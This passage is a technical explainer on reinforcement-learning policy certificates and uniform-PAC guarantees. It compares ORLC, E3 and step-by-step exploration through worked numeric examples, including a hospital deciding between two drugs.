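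For example, suppose a task has two steps. The chosen action at step 2 has an estimated reward of 0.6 and a margin of 0.1, so its value is between 0.5 and 0.7. The chosen action at step 1 has an estimated reward of 0.4 and a margin of 0.05, and it always leads to the same state at step 2. The value of the policy is then between 0.85 and 1.15, and the certificate is 0.30.

The lower value is harder to justify than the upper one. The learner uses the same data to choose the policy and to evaluate it, so the usual theorems about averages do not apply directly. One remedy is to allow for every possible error in the transition probabilities, but this widens the margin by a factor of the square root of the number of states. Dann and colleagues instead bound the error in predicting the best policy's value, because that value does not depend on the data. They then subtract an allowance for the difference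 in value between the best policy and the chosen one. The gap between the upper and lower values at the next step limits that difference.

Computing lower values also speeds up learning, because they show how far the optimistic values can be from the truth, and the learner can then use smaller bonuses. The number of episodes with a certificate above ε is at most, ignoring constants and logarithms,

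SAH²/ε² + S²AH³/ε.

ORLC was the first algorithm to reach the best possible PAC rate for small ε, but ε may have to be very small. With ten states, four actions, H = 10 and ε = 0.5, the first term is 16,000 and the second is 800,000. With the other values unchanged, the first term is larger only when ε is below 0.01. The formula also assumes that the environment works the same way at every step.

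An organisation that has to stop early can keep the policy with the smallest certificate so far. This gives it a guarantee for the whole task, which Huang and colleagues found missing from the standard bonus-based algorithm. But while large parts of the task are unexplored, even the smallest certificate may be close to H. In that case, a certificate for the first few steps is more informative.

### How well the certificates predicted bad policies

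Dann and colleagues extended the method to tasks in which each episode comes with background information, such as a patient's medical history. The certificate then depends on the patient, so a doctor can take over when it rises for an unusual patient.

They tested this version on a simulated task with 10 states, 40 actions and five steps. After two million episodes, they made previously rare kinds of cases common, and both the policy's shortfall and the certificates jumped. Over four million episodes, the correlation between the shortfall and the certificates was 0.94.

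In a one-step task with 40 actions, the correlation was 0.88. When the certificate was above 0.2, the policy was more than 0.2 worse than the best in just over 42% of cases, so a supervisor who stepped in at that threshold would have done so unnecessarily more than half the time.

A third simulation had 100 actions and no background information. The learner occasionally retried poor actions to confirm they were poor, and the certificates rose when it did. A simpler warning system that only checks for unfamiliar patients would have missed these drops in performance.

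Dann and colleagues prove that the sum of the certificates has an upper bound of the same order as the best bounds on regret. This is weaker than the claim in Steier's 2025 survey that the sum tracks regret up to minor terms. The sum can be much larger than the actual regret, as the frequent false alarms suggest.

For tasks with background information, Dann and colleagues prove only a bound on the sum of the certificates. They also construct an example in which the certificates exceed a fixed threshold infinitely often, though less and less frequently. The margins in this version grow as data on other cases accumulate, so an action the learner abandoned can become attractive again.

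### Predicting the path or observing it

Huang and colleagues' Δ is closely related to ORLC's certificate. If we ignore caps on the values, the gap between ORLC's upper and lower values at one step is the expected gap at the next step plus twice the margin at the current step. The certificate is therefore twice the expected sum of the margins along the policy's path, much as Δ is twice the average sum of the bonuses along the path.

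ORLC predicts the path with estimated transition probabilities, so its certificate is ready before anyone follows the policy. Huang and colleagues' learner instead observes the path in N real episodes, so its certificate is ready only after the batch. However, this learner does not need a table of transition probabilities and can handle tasks with too many states to list.

In a small tabular problem, one can combine the two methods. If the learner plans only for the first h steps and sets both the upper and lower values after step h to zero, the gap between the upper and lower values at the start certifies the policy for those steps before it runs. An organisation could then check the certificate before giving the policy to 10,000 people. The bound would hold for the entire batch because the policy does not change. But ORLC's limit on the number of large certificates assumes that the learner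 updates its policy after every episode, so that limit would not carry over to large batches.

### Counting the bad episodes at every accuracy

The uniform-PAC criterion from *Unifying PAC and Regret* limits bad episodes without identifying them. Suppose a learner with H = 3 satisfies it with a bound of 100/ε² and δ = 0.05. With 95% probability, all of the following are then true at once, along with the corresponding statements for every other value of ε:

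| Shortfall | Largest number of episodes with a greater shortfall |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 400 |
| 0.1 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 1,000,000 |

If we rank all episodes from worst to best, the k-th worst has a shortfall of at most 10/√k. This ranking ignores when the episodes took place. The bound allows a learner to have its 100 worst episodes at the beginning, or to have one in every 10,000 episodes, with the last in episode 1,000,000. In episode 500,000, a supervisor therefore cannot tell from the bound whether the next policy will be good.

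Dann and colleagues satisfy the criterion with a bonus that depends on how often the learner has tried an action, not on how many episodes have passed. For a one-step task with two actions and δ = 0.05, their bonus is about 0.48 after 40 trials of an action and stays there until the learner tries that action again. If the action is 0.5 worse than the best and the estimates are accurate, the learner never tries it again.

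The drawback is a small risk that bad luck early on will make the learner give up the best action for good. Dann and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this trade-off. If an algorithm makes only a limited number of mistakes at a small enough ε, then on some problems its expected regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

However, a uniform-PAC bound also limits regret, with probability at least 1 − δ. Regret is the sum of all shortfalls, which equals the area under the curve of the number of episodes that fall short by more than ε, plotted against ε. In the example, this area is at most 2√(100K) for K episodes. For 10,000 episodes, the bound is 2,000, or an average shortfall of 0.2 per episode.

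Steier gives the correct formula for this conversion but wrongly explains it by saying that the loss in each bad episode is at most ε. An episode counts as bad when its loss exceeds ε, and that loss may be as large as H.

He also writes that sufficiently tight regret bounds convert back into PAC guarantees. This holds under his definition of PAC, which only requires the algorithm to output one good policy, because the algorithm can pick at random from the policies it played. The conversion does not bound the number of mistakes. Dann and colleagues prove that an algorithm can satisfy a regret bound and still make infinitely many mistakes of a fixed size.

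ORLC also satisfies the uniform-PAC criterion. Every bad episode has a large certificate, and the number of large certificates is limited. The supervisor therefore gets a warning before each bad episode, along with some false alarms.

### Larger problems

*Policy Certificates* covers tasks with a finite number of states, but Uniform-PAC guarantees now extend beyond such tasks. *Uniform-PAC Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) gave the first ones for problems described by known features, but did not establish how close its rates are to the best possible. *Uniform-PAC Guarantees for Model-Based RL with Bounded Eluder Dimension* (2023) extended the guarantees to more general models of the environment. The eluder dimension measures roughly how many times a new observation can differ substantially from the prediction of a model fitted to all the earlier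 ones.

Steier lists uniform-PAC guarantees for very large neural networks as an open problem, at least under conditions checkable from data. He thinks neural networks trained in the usual way largely lack PAC guarantees.

He recommends a test before relying on guarantees for linear features. The test is to collect data with a random policy, fit the values step by step, and check the prediction errors on held-out data. Errors that grow over the horizon suggest that the features are inadequate. However, the test would not have found the missing gene in the earlier drug example, because without the gene among the features, the new drug's 72% cure rate looks the same in the held-out data as in the rest.

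### Four guarantees for one treatment decision

A small example shows how the guarantees differ. A hospital chooses between two drugs for a treatment with three visits. Drug A gives rewards of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2, a total of 1.4. Drug B gives 0.5 at each of the first two visits and 0.3 at the third unless the patient has developed a certain reaction. The hospital has always transferred patients with this reaction elsewhere, so the reaction's frequency is known but the third reward for these patients is not. That reward could be anything from 0 to 1.

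The learner has run a large enough batch with each drug to make all other errors negligible, and ε is 0.1. E3 then explores if the chance of reaching an unknown state is above 0.1/(2 × 3), or about 1.7%.

| | If all patients on B react | If 1% of patients on B react | Part of the task covered | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step exploration | A certified | A certified | First two visits | After a batch |
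| E3 | No certificate; explores with B | A certified | All three visits | Before use |
| Certificate for every episode | Runs B, certificate 1.0 | Runs A, certificate about 0 | All three visits | Before use |
| Uniform-PAC | No figure for either drug | No figure for either drug | All episodes together | Before learning starts |

If all patients on B react, B is worth between 1.0 and 2.0. A is better by 0.2 over the first two visits, so step-by-step exploration certifies A for those visits, but A could still be 0.6 worse than B over the whole treatment. An optimistic learner runs B because it might be worth 2.0, and its certificate is 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0. This bound is loose because it uses only B's own upper and lower values. The only alternative, A, is worth 1.4, so B can fall short by at most 0.4.

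If only 1% react, B is worth at most 1.307, so A is certainly better. Step-by-step exploration can also certify A for the whole treatment, but only after one more batch.

E3 is less efficient if 5% of patients on B react. B is then worth at most 1.335, so there is no reason to give it to anyone. E3 still explores with B because 5% is above the threshold of 1.7%, and its test does not account for how much the unknown state could add to B's total. A learner that publishes certificates would run A, with a certificate of about zero.

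A supervisor can use a step-by-step certificate to choose a policy to keep in use while exploration continues, provided someone checks its later steps separately. E3 labels each plan as exploration or exploitation, so the hospital knows in advance when patients are serving as test subjects. With a certificate for each episode, the supervisor can set a limit and reject any policy whose certificate exceeds it. A uniform-PAC bound can help the supervisor decide whether to start the programme at all, for example by bounding how many patients could receive a treatment more than 0.5 worse than the best.

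Steier advises organisations to deploy a policy only once its certificate is below their tolerance, and to collect more data until then. In this example, the only useful data come from patients who take B. If every patient on B reacts and the supervisor always rejects B, the learner never finds out how the reaction turns out, and A's possible shortfall stays at 0.6. To find out, the hospital has to give B to someone, perhaps volunteers. It can tell them beforehand that B may be up to 0.4 worse than A on average, although an individual patient may lose more.
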